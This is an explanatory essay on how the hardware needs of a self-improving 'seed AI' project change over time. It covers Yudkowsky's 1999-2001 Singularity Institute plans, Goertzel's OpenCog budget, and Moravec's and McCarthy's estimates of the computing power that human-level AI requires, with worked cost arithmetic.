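# How the Hardware Needs of a Seed AI Project Change from Early Research to the Final System

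## Why the hardware a seed AI project needs changes over time

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence program that can redesign itself repeatedly, starting below human ability and rising past it. In 1965, before the term existed, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument starts with a machine already past the human level, but a seed AI project has to start with an ordinary program and a modest budget. The computers it can afford in its first year may be thousands of times too weak for the final system.

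The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose Singularity Institute opened in July 2000 to build such a program. In *Re: seed AI*, a post to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) added that the program is "initially dumber than human", redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again. It also gave an existing example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had shown promise at game-playing and circuit design.

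Later definitions differ on how much people help. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on a discussion site, describes a program that rewrites itself without human intervention. Yudkowsky's own account was less strict. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a 2007 paper in which Yudkowsky wrote that true self-improvement appears only after the AI has general intelligence and a good grasp of how its own parts fit together. The timing matters a great deal for hardware because, if self-improvement arrives late, people do most of the early work, and they can write much of a program on a machine that could never run the finished product.

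Yampolskiy (2015) still used the term "seed AI" in the title of a survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. "Recursive self-improvement" is now the more common phrase, though it refers to the process rather than the program. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes one from 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who applied the phrase to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. They expected current trends to lead to such a system "given enough compute" (computing power).

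### Measuring computation and its price

Present-day AI systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts until the system performs well. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it each time someone asks it a question. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote about hardware to run a seed AI, because he expected programmers to write most of it by hand. A laboratory that trains its models has to do a huge computation before it has anything to run. "Adequate hardware", his phrase for what the last stage requires, therefore has to mean enough computing power to run or train the final system with the software available at that time.

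Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts the total number of operations, and FLOP/s counts how many a machine performs each second. Training needs are usually given as totals, because a slower machine can do the same job over a longer time, while inference needs are usually given as rates, because answers must arrive soon enough to be useful.

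Price-performance is computation per dollar of hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual measure as FLOP/s per dollar and notes that it commonly leaves out the cost of energy. Multiplying this measure by the number of seconds the hardware runs gives total computation per dollar. A hypothetical $30,000 chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could perform roughly 9.5 x 10^22 FLOP in three years (about 95 million seconds), or about 3 x 10^18 FLOP per dollar. No chip runs at full speed for three years, so a third of that, 10^18 FLOP per dollar, is a more realistic round number.

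### A fixed ability gets cheaper while the target rises

People often run together two claims about hardware and AI, and most of the confusion on this subject comes from doing so.

One claim is that the hardware needed for a fixed ability falls as software improves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tested this at OpenAI by counting the FLOP that later systems needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. By 2019 the figure had fallen 44-fold. Chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same years. The two gains multiply, so a project that needed only AlexNet's accuracy could have achieved it for about 1/480 of the original cost.

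The other claim is that a project aims for greater ability at each stage. Almost nobody used those savings just to reproduce AlexNet with less computation. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

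AI is getting cheaper, but the largest projects still have huge budgets. Readers who consider only one of these facts may wrongly conclude that the final system will eventually fit on a desktop computer, or that nobody can begin without a vast cluster.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula holds the two claims apart:

*Hardware needed = (hardware needed with today's software for the target ability) / (efficiency gained since)*

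*Cost = hardware needed / computation per dollar*

The rising target enters above the line of the first fraction and better software enters below it. Better chips enter only in the cost.

The following numbers are illustrative. A project has $1 million, which today buys 10^24 FLOP. With today's software, its final system would need 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much, which would cost $10 billion. Suppose the project instead keeps working for four years while software efficiency triples every year and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year. Software efficiency will then have risen 81-fold, reducing the need to about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, and a dollar will buy 3.8 times as much computation. The hardware for the final system would then cost about $32 million.

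A small organisation might conceivably raise that sum, but not $10 billion. However, the result depends very heavily on the assumed tripling. Hernandez and Brown's image systems doubled in efficiency every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table below keeps the growth in price-performance at 1.4 and changes only the software.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Bill after four years | Years until $1 million is enough |
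|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 x 10^26 | $32 million | 6.4 |
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 1.25 x 10^27 | $325 million | 10.8 |
| None | 10^28 | $2.6 billion | 27 |

The bill is ten times larger at the slower measured rate of software progress than with a tripling. With no software progress, the project would depend on chip makers alone and would wait more than 25 years for its original million to be enough.

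The project may also raise its ambitions. At the assumed rates, the cost of any fixed ability falls by a factor of 3 x 1.4 = 4.2 each year, so the project's bills will still rise if its needs, as measured in today's software, grow by more than a factor of 4.2 a year. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a pessimistic position, which he does not hold, that most interesting tasks demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If so, even a modest rise in ambition would be ruinously expensive. In his optimistic scenario, the AI improves itself by rewriting its own software or getting far more hardware, and the efficiency rate would then increase late in the project. Assuming a constant rate, whether three or any other number, rules out both possibilities.

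The exact dollar figures are uncertain for other reasons too. They cover only the final training run, and leave out salaries, failed runs and the previous four years of experiments. Price and efficiency are also hard to separate. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training an image system to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. That drop combines the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the chips.

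The 10^28 figure is the least certain, because nobody can measure what a system needs before anyone has built one like it. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early guide for supporters of Yudkowsky's goal, conceded that no one was completely sure how much computing power the final step would take. An error of a factor of 100 in that estimate changes the projected cost by the same factor.

### What a weak machine can and cannot do

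For four years, the project in the example has only a machine 10,000 times too small for the final system. The project can certainly write and debug code, since most programming errors show up on small inputs as readily as on large ones. It can also test parts of the system separately, such as the memory without the planner, and compare methods at small scale by training two designs on a little data to see which learns faster.

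Comparisons of this kind need care even when the machine is big enough. When Hernandez and Brown first ran theirs, many of the systems reached AlexNet's accuracy on the same pass through the data, the 31st, because they shared a setting that cut the size of each training adjustment tenfold at that point. Smoothing out this cut often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. A small project choosing between designs based on a twofold difference could easily choose the wrong one.

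A weak machine cannot show abilities that appear only at scale. Yudkowsky's example in *The Plan to Singularity* was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He described its makers as adding computing power until it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The example is weaker than it looks, because he also used Deep Blue as his model of software that improves *continuously* with better hardware. On that description, Deep Blue gained no new ability, and its play got steadily stronger until it surpassed Kasparov's. A team with a slower computer could have watched the improvement and perhaps extrapolated it, but could not have won the match or proved to a doubtful sponsor that a win was coming.

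A more serious worry is that weak hardware might block the research itself. Yudkowsky raised it within weeks of claiming the term. In *Re: Blue Gene* (1999), a post about a planned IBM supercomputer, he expected any decent seed AI to adapt itself to the new machine without much trouble, but feared that his side might be unable to develop the seed's architecture without such hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already gone further in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), arguing that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. This worry concerns the formula's divisor, software efficiency, which does not grow simply because time passes. Someone has to discover each improvement, and if discovery needs big computers, a project with small ones stays in the bottom row of the table unless other people's discoveries reach it.

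*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk in which Sandberg and Carl Shulman found the link between hardware and AI performance weak in many fields, though real in chess, computer vision and some others. They also observed that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had brought no comparable growth in machine intelligence. The 300,000-fold growth in training computation began two years later with AlexNet, so their conclusion probably understates the importance of hardware.

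### Hardware overhang

Sandberg and Shulman considered whether hardware or software would be the last obstacle to human-level AI. They reasoned that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving while researchers are stuck, so by the time they solve the problem, far more hardware will be available than one such AI needs.

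That surplus is called hardware overhang, a situation in which much more hardware already exists than a new AI program needs. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, concludes that one powerful AI system would then very soon be followed by a large number of them. In the opposite case, AI Impacts notes, the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

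An overhang can also appear suddenly. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* uses the word for the arrival of new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Training can also create an overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the hardware assembled to train an AI can run it afterwards. In the worked example, doing 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes a cluster that performs about 1.4 x 10^19 FLOP/s. If one running copy of the finished system needs 10^15 FLOP/s (another invented figure), the same cluster can run about 14,000 copies the day after training ends.

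Overhang determines whether hardware for the final system will be a major expense. A group that finishes its software late may already own adequate hardware, while one that finishes early has to raise money for it or wait. It is therefore useful to ask of any such project, from 1960s robotics to today's language models, what ran on weak hardware, what had to wait, and who paid the difference. In the example, the difference after four years is $31 million. A donor, an investor or a paying customer could cover it. If none of them will, the project can wait another two and a half years for better software and cheaper chips to close the gap.

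## Yudkowsky's seed AI plan, 1999 to 2001

In *SITE*, a mailing-list message sent on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced that *The Plan to Singularity* was open to the public, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. The book-length plan covers programming, fundraising and publicity. It also sets out, stage by stage, which parts of a seed AI could run on ordinary computers and which would need a supercomputer.

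Yudkowsky thought software was the hard part, and he rejected the older hope that a mind needs only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He argued that the founders of AI had worked on computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator, so they naturally favoured theories of the mind that promised success on such machines. His argument that weak hardware misleads researchers fits poorly with his own plan, whose first programs would run on PCs.

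### Shortcuts first

The plan had two software projects, Flare and Aicore, and volunteers around the world were to help write both. Flare was a programming language meant to make complicated programs easier to write. Aicore was the AI itself, a general framework to which programmers could add modules, each with knowledge of one field such as chess or stock prices. Yudkowsky hoped companies would adopt Aicore because it cut the cost of writing and debugging software, and that an AI industry would grow around it.

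The first version, Aicore One, would leave out most of what makes a seed AI difficult. It would not be able to alter its own architecture, learn a new field without help or adjust when programmers changed its design. People would write its modules by hand, and could include knowledge that it had no way of learning. Yudkowsky planned to drop such shortcuts later, as more programmers joined and computing power became cheaper. He expected the first releases to be very slow and use a great deal of memory even with the shortcuts. As one remedy, he mentioned in passing that the program could learn its rules on a SPARC, a powerful workstation of the time, and then run them on a PC. AI companies now do something similar when they train a model on a huge cluster and run each copy on far fewer chips.

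Yudkowsky modeled this stage on Eurisko, a program that combined general rules of thumb with detailed models of particular fields. Lenat ran it in the early 1980s on Xerox workstations designed for the programming language Lisp, which were far slower than a PC of 2000. Yudkowsky considered a program promising if it did at least one thing that no human had done, and Eurisko had met that test in several fields. A lack of hardware was therefore unlikely to delay Aicore One. Eurisko is much weaker evidence about hardware needs in the later stages, since it never improved itself to anywhere near human ability. Its source code was also unavailable, so Yudkowsky could not run or inspect the program he was trying to match.

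Aicore Two would let copies on users' computers share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that together the copies might become one of the largest uses of computing power on Earth, but he expected no copy to become more intelligent than its own machine allowed. A million PCs testing small improvements would do a lot of useful tuning, but they would not combine into one powerful mind.

The next step would be a self-optimising compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a chip can execute, and this one would understand programs well enough to rewrite them for speed, including its own. Slow programs would then run as fast as hand-tuned code, a gain that would otherwise require better chips. Aicore Three would begin to remove the shortcuts. Yudkowsky noted that removing them takes computing power, but he would not commit to waiting for faster machines, because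 they might not arrive in time.

The final version, Elisson, would do everything that earlier versions had left out because it was too slow for users or needed a major supercomputer. Yudkowsky did not mind that desktop computers could not support real intelligence, as long as the desktop versions came steadily closer to the final design. The staged approach depends on this condition, because if the best design for a PC differs from the best design for a supercomputer, years of work on PCs would lead the project away from Elisson, just as small computers had supposedly led the founders of AI astray.

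When he wrote about Blue Gene, Yudkowsky also worried that the seed might need such a machine just to start rewriting assembly code, the low-level instructions that a chip executes. In the plan, the AI learns to do this at the compiler stage, well before anyone rents a supercomputer. If it needed the supercomputer first, the project would get stuck halfway, with no dramatic result to show a donor.

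### When the hardware runs out

Yudkowsky imagined the turning point as a breakthrough in the laboratory. Elisson rewrites itself with much greater creativity and shows flashes of intelligence, but "perceptibly runs up against the limit of the hardware lying around". The project then needs adequate hardware, and Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- The machines in the Singularity Institute's basement are already powerful enough, and hardware is not a problem.
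- A supercomputer is powerful enough, and the institute rents one for a few days for "a couple of million bucks".
- No existing computer is powerful enough. The attempt on the best one fails, and research continues until a significantly better supercomputer appears.

Renting the hardware for a few days could be enough because Elisson only had to get close to human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected it to improve itself from there, a claim that researchers still dispute.

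Yudkowsky also had a political reason to rent. An earlier version of the plan would have run the final program on computers all over the Internet, but he abandoned the idea because such a public project would be a tempting target for protest and regulation. He preferred to rent a supercomputer quietly from a vendor who either shared his aims or chose to overlook them. A project that rents this way needs the owner's consent as well as enough money.

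Waiting for faster computers would avoid rent but take a long time. If computing power doubles every two years, supercomputers that are ten times too weak will take more than six years to become powerful enough, unless better software reduces the power needed. Yudkowsky did not think the project could count on having six years. He feared that nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would lead to a war that destroyed humanity, and he chose 2010 as the probable deadline for finishing the seed AI first.

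Yudkowsky also had a plan in case he missed the deadline. He expected nanotechnology to produce enormously powerful computers, on which a cruder "brute-force" seed AI could make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He thought designing such a program in advance was the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology.

It is less clear how the team would know which of the three situations it was in. If Elisson failed on the best available supercomputer, the cause might be too little computing power or a design mistake, and the failed run alone would not show which. The team could get some evidence by running the program on a quarter, then half, then all of its hardware to see whether performance was still rising. The plan did call for software that improves continuously with better hardware, but for a commercial reason. Yudkowsky wanted consumers and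 companies to keep buying faster computers, because their purchases paid for chip factories, and manufacturers increasingly built supercomputers from thousands of ordinary processors.

### Who would pay

Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to get started, and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for at least three years. That would support one developer working on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore. He also described what other sums would make possible, though he warned that the figures might not even be the right order of magnitude.

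| Funding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Part-time volunteers and very slow progress |
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit that can accept donations and apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, offices and at least a minimal Elisson project, with supercomputer time left for later |
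| About $100 million to $1 billion | Full research on Elisson, and possibly a supercomputer of the institute's own |

Renting a supercomputer for the final run would cost $2 million, which is 20 times the starting budget but only 2 percent of a $100 million budget. That was a serious obstacle for a small institute, while a large one would spend far more on its staff. More money would mostly make the work faster. Yudkowsky thought the institute could probably reach its goal without ever growing beyond a couple of dozen people, if it had unlimited time.

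Yudkowsky expected the early money to come from private foundations and wealthy individuals. Foundations usually pay for a particular project, so the institute might have to work on whatever they would support. As a last resort, he was prepared to develop an AI that taught mathematics to children. Individuals could give money for any purpose, and he thought only their money could get the institute to its largest stage. He ruled out venture capital because an investor would probably insist on keeping the code private, which would make the project lose its volunteers, and because building a company first would take too long.

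A couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, provided the money to open the Singularity Institute. By April 2001, Yudkowsky had noted in the plan that much of it was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open-source software, and it might not need to create an AI industry. A private team would design the seed AI in three stages, with the old strategy as a fallback. The new approach was expected to need fewer resources, but it gave up the volunteers, the commercial users and the computers those users would have bought, so donors would have to pay for everything.

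### The estimate falls in January 2001

In a mailing-list discussion on 18 January 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI. He now believed he could build it himself on a Beowulf cluster, a set of ordinary computers linked to work as one. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If he was right, the project could buy its own hardware and keep it in a basement.

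His reason was that neurons are slow. He put their speed at 200 Hz, or 200 steps a second, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at once. Yudkowsky argued that it uses most of this parallel power to fit naturally serial work, in which each operation depends on the one before, into a single neural step. He wrote that a computer running at 200 Hz would need massive parallel power just to run a spreadsheet. A 2 GHz chip completes 10 million cycles in one neural step, so it can do the operations one after another.

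A hypothetical example shows how the saving could be so large. Suppose a decision involves 14 yes-or-no questions in a row, and each answer determines the next question. A fast serial machine answers 14 questions. A machine with time for only one step has to answer all 16,383 possible questions at the same time, which is about 1,200 times as much work.

The argument fails wherever the brain's work really is parallel. Early vision, for instance, applies similar operations to many points in an image, and a fast chip still has to do them all. If such work makes up even 1 percent of the brain's computation, the total saving cannot exceed a factor of 100. To save a factor of 1,000, a fast chip must be able to avoid at least 99.9 percent of the computation. Yudkowsky gave no measurement of how much it could avoid.

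Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked him for a write-up, evidence and preferably peer review, along with a development plan and a plan for funding and staff. Yudkowsky replied that he was "not making a career out of that argument". He saw it as his responsibility to choose the best argument available and base his best guess on it, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. He planned for the institute to first obtain tax-exempt status, and for himself to work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start. The institute would then raise money, find engineers and hire them. His plan has no step for obtaining computers, which makes sense if a cheap cluster is enough.

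That answer was frank, but it leaves the new estimate with very little support. The estimate fell because Yudkowsky had thought of a new argument about the brain, not because anyone had written a program that did the same task with a thousandth of the computation. At the pace of Hernandez and Brown's image systems, a thousandfold improvement would have taken more than 13 years. Their measured gain was also secure, whereas a better argument could have raised Yudkowsky's figure again. Moravec had estimated the brain's power by a different method, and in 2021 Yudkowsky criticised estimates of this kind.

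### From the brain to 32 processors

In the same message, Yudkowsky mentioned his earlier estimate that human equivalence would take 10^17 operations per second, a speed he had expected computers to reach in 2025. If his cut applies to that figure, the new requirement was 10^13 to 10^14. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work on how to give an AI benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) put the speed of a single chip in March 2001 at around a billion operations per second. At that speed, even the lower requirement would have taken about 10,000 chips, a very large Beowulf cluster.

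A much smaller estimate was circulating by August. In *The Dazzle Effect*, a mailing list post, Hixson (2001) recalled a projection that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz. He thought the projection came from *Creating Friendly AI* but was not certain, so this second-hand figure deserves some caution. The table compares it with the other figures, assuming one operation per processor cycle.

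| Computer or estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's earlier estimate for human equivalence | 10^17 |
| Blue Gene, as IBM planned it for 2005 | 10^15 |
| The earlier estimate after the cut | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 32 processors at 2 GHz | 6.4 x 10^10 |
| One chip in March 2001 | 10^9 |

The cut took Blue Gene from being 100 times too weak for a human-equivalent AI to being 10 to 100 times more powerful than necessary. The 32 processors would still have been roughly 150 to 1,500 times too weak. Both numbers could be right if a seed AI needs far less power to start than a human-equivalent mind needs to run. The AI would then have to make up the difference by improving its own software, or the institute would have to buy more computers.

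Hixson guessed that by the end of 2001 anyone could assemble twice the minimum system for about $10,000. A rack of 64 machines early in 2002 would cost less than $20,000, or about $310 each, which looks optimistic. Even at five times that price, 32 machines would have cost about $50,000, which a small nonprofit could afford and which was a fortieth of the $2 million supercomputer rental. Hixson added that software was still the obstacle.

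### Why the institute did not build it

The Singularity Institute never produced a working seed AI. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as an organisation that had led the study of advanced AI's impact since 2000 and had become a meeting point for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. Its annual conference drew about 1,000 people. The institute later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concentrated on the theory of making advanced AI safe.

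*Creating Friendly AI* already contained part of the reason for the change. Yudkowsky wrote there that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build an AI, and that it probably depends on how clever the researchers are. He thought the intelligence needed to create AI started far above human levels and would fall as computers improved, until the best of the existing projects had enough. Anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary PC chip of the time, would have to be "vastly smarter than I am", he wrote. People usually expected instead that someone would create AI once computing power reached the level of a human brain.

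Yudkowsky thought that waiting for better hardware would make a project's job easier, but would also make its rivals' jobs easier. A single computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain might allow someone to create AI by accident. Better hardware would not reduce the understanding needed to make an AI benevolent, so the longer the wait, the more likely it was that someone could build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. He concluded that a benevolent AI should come soon after AI first became computationally feasible.

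In 2001 this was an argument for hurrying, but Yudkowsky later drew the opposite lesson for his own project. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he explained that he had come to see how easily a self-improving AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, and that he should not build one before he knew exactly how to make it safe. Faster computers could not solve that problem. Elisson was therefore never built, and nobody tested his hardware estimates on either a cluster or a supercomputer.

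### Goertzel's request in 2010

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who led the open-source project OpenCog, also planned to use existing hardware, and he implemented more of his plan. He had been refining his design since about 1996, and between 1998 and 2001 his company Webmind had a research team of 45 people. By 2010 he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design. He believed the computers then available were adequate to complete it, and he published a budget for an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child.

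The budget covered 33 people. Ten would develop the AI, five would make the software run efficiently on networks of multiprocessor machines, and ten would work on robots and virtual worlds. The rest would test, document and manage the project. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Goertzel rounded this up to $5 million to include "a powerful arsenal of hardware" and a good office, which left about $700,000 a year, or 14 percent of the total, for both. Five years in the United States would cost $25 million, and a team abroad with more local staff could do the work for $10 million.

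This was a large request compared with Yudkowsky's starting budget of $100,000, but both men thought most of the money should go to people. Goertzel's annual cost was about 50 times higher because he wanted 33 experienced staff instead of two developers. His budget also left out the expensive later work, including the hardware for a system of adult or superhuman ability. The toddler was meant to attract funding for that work.

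OpenCog had enough support in 2010 to keep a handful of people working for about two years. Goertzel had spoken to people who could have paid for the full project, and many were interested but not confident enough that it would succeed. He complained that a donor who consulted an expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that to attract full funding he needed a demonstration as striking as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously, and that he would have to produce it without that funding.

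## Moravec's one-MIPS computers and estimates from the brain

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both thought that a small team could do its early work on computers it could already afford. Moravec had come to doubt this as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, while working on stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing two camera images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the mainframe he used was far too slow to do even this in real time, and stereoscopic vision is a small part of what a nervous system does.

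The mainframe was a PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). In his 1998 paper, Moravec blamed machines of this speed for most of AI's slow progress. He wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

### Why AI stayed at 1 MIPS

AI researchers mostly took the improvement in computers as a lower price instead of a higher speed.

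| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Then the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, who would only pay for medium-sized machines, and military research money fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine was about the cheapest computer anyone would want, so researchers could save little by buying a smaller one. The power available to each AI program then roughly doubled every year, reaching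 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether this history showed that progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one in the field. If it depended on the typical one, sponsors could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites to the other 1 percent would have gained them about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90 percent.

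Cheap special-purpose machines had not helped either. They usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers could do the same work for less money. In 1992 Moravec tried to adapt his robot program to a CM-2, which had 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, equivalent to two of the workstations on his desk.

Moravec later built a small model of the tradeoff between spending on researchers and spending on computers. He assumed that a researcher and a basic workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS. He also assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

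| Researchers | Computing power each, in basic workstations | Year the hardware is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Dismissing 99 percent of the staff saves only six years, because computers improve quickly anyway. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years, since many depend on luck and therefore on how many people are trying. Hanson replied that the model needed a rule for how discoveries depend on people and machines. He noted that if a crowd of researchers worked as efficiently as a few, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

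### What each speed made possible

Moravec's main evidence that hardware set the pace was thirty years of computer vision.

| Speed | What a vision program could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features such as roads, as the Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
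| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Speed also changed which kind of program worked best. At 1 MIPS, efficient hand-crafted code gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many hypotheses that a learning procedure set its parameters better than an overworked programmer could. The first good programs for reading printed text, at the end of the 1980s, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but programs that learned from examples began to replace them once computers passed 100 MIPS. A team that spent the 1980s perfecting its letter detectors was therefore working on a method that faster computers would soon make obsolete. Patience does not remove this drawback of starting on weak hardware.

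The last row of the table counts against Moravec's argument, though, because researchers had already found a working method on computers 1,000 times too slow for a robot to use it. No robot in 1998 had 10,000 MIPS, so Moravec inferred the row from programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS and would therefore take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

Slow hardware does more harm when a project needs many long runs. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, and anyone who found a mistake at the end would have had to start again.

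### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how much more powerful computers needed to become. The retina detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do, so he could compare the two directly.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals an edge or a motion in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
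2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of it, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. A machine with human abilities would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000.

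The third step is the weakest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large as the retina. In the same peer commentary, Sandberg compared neuron counts instead. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies a total of 1 to 10 million MIPS. He also estimated 10 billion MIPS from the links between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should get the most computation it can from each unit of volume. That is plausible, but the lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13 years of annual doubling.

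His own estimate had risen over the years, as Moravec later explained.

| When he made it | Basis | Operations per second | Where the power would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in the brain and in circuits | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | The retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
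| 1998 | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 article, Moravec still thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. He later pushed the date back by more than four decades, mostly because he assumed a much smaller budget. In 1974 he had calculated that the cost of transistors was falling 100-fold every decade. At that pace, needing 100 times more computing power adds ten years. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, adds over thirty.

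### McCarthy's opposite view

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that computers from three decades earlier were already "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". A computer of that era, the PDP-10, had one hundred-millionth of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain. McCarthy also thought that an AI might raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, as a seed AI is meant to, but that no program was yet good enough to begin.

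McCarthy thought that if a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. His example was the board game Go, in which people divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs lacked this ability and made up for it with an enormous amount of computation, but nobody had managed to do the same in Go, where programs still played very badly.

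Nine years later AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that used neural networks and a great deal of computation, beat one of the world's best Go players, roughly as Moravec would have expected. The win doesn't refute McCarthy's claim, and no success with a large computer could, because a program that needs far less computation might also exist. That also makes his claim not very useful to someone planning a project.

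Some evidence counts against Moravec. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch reminded him that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but had achieved little. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that computers had probably long matched a honeybee's brain in computing power, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors. Moravec could point to mobile robots, which were unable to cross a room reliably in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998.

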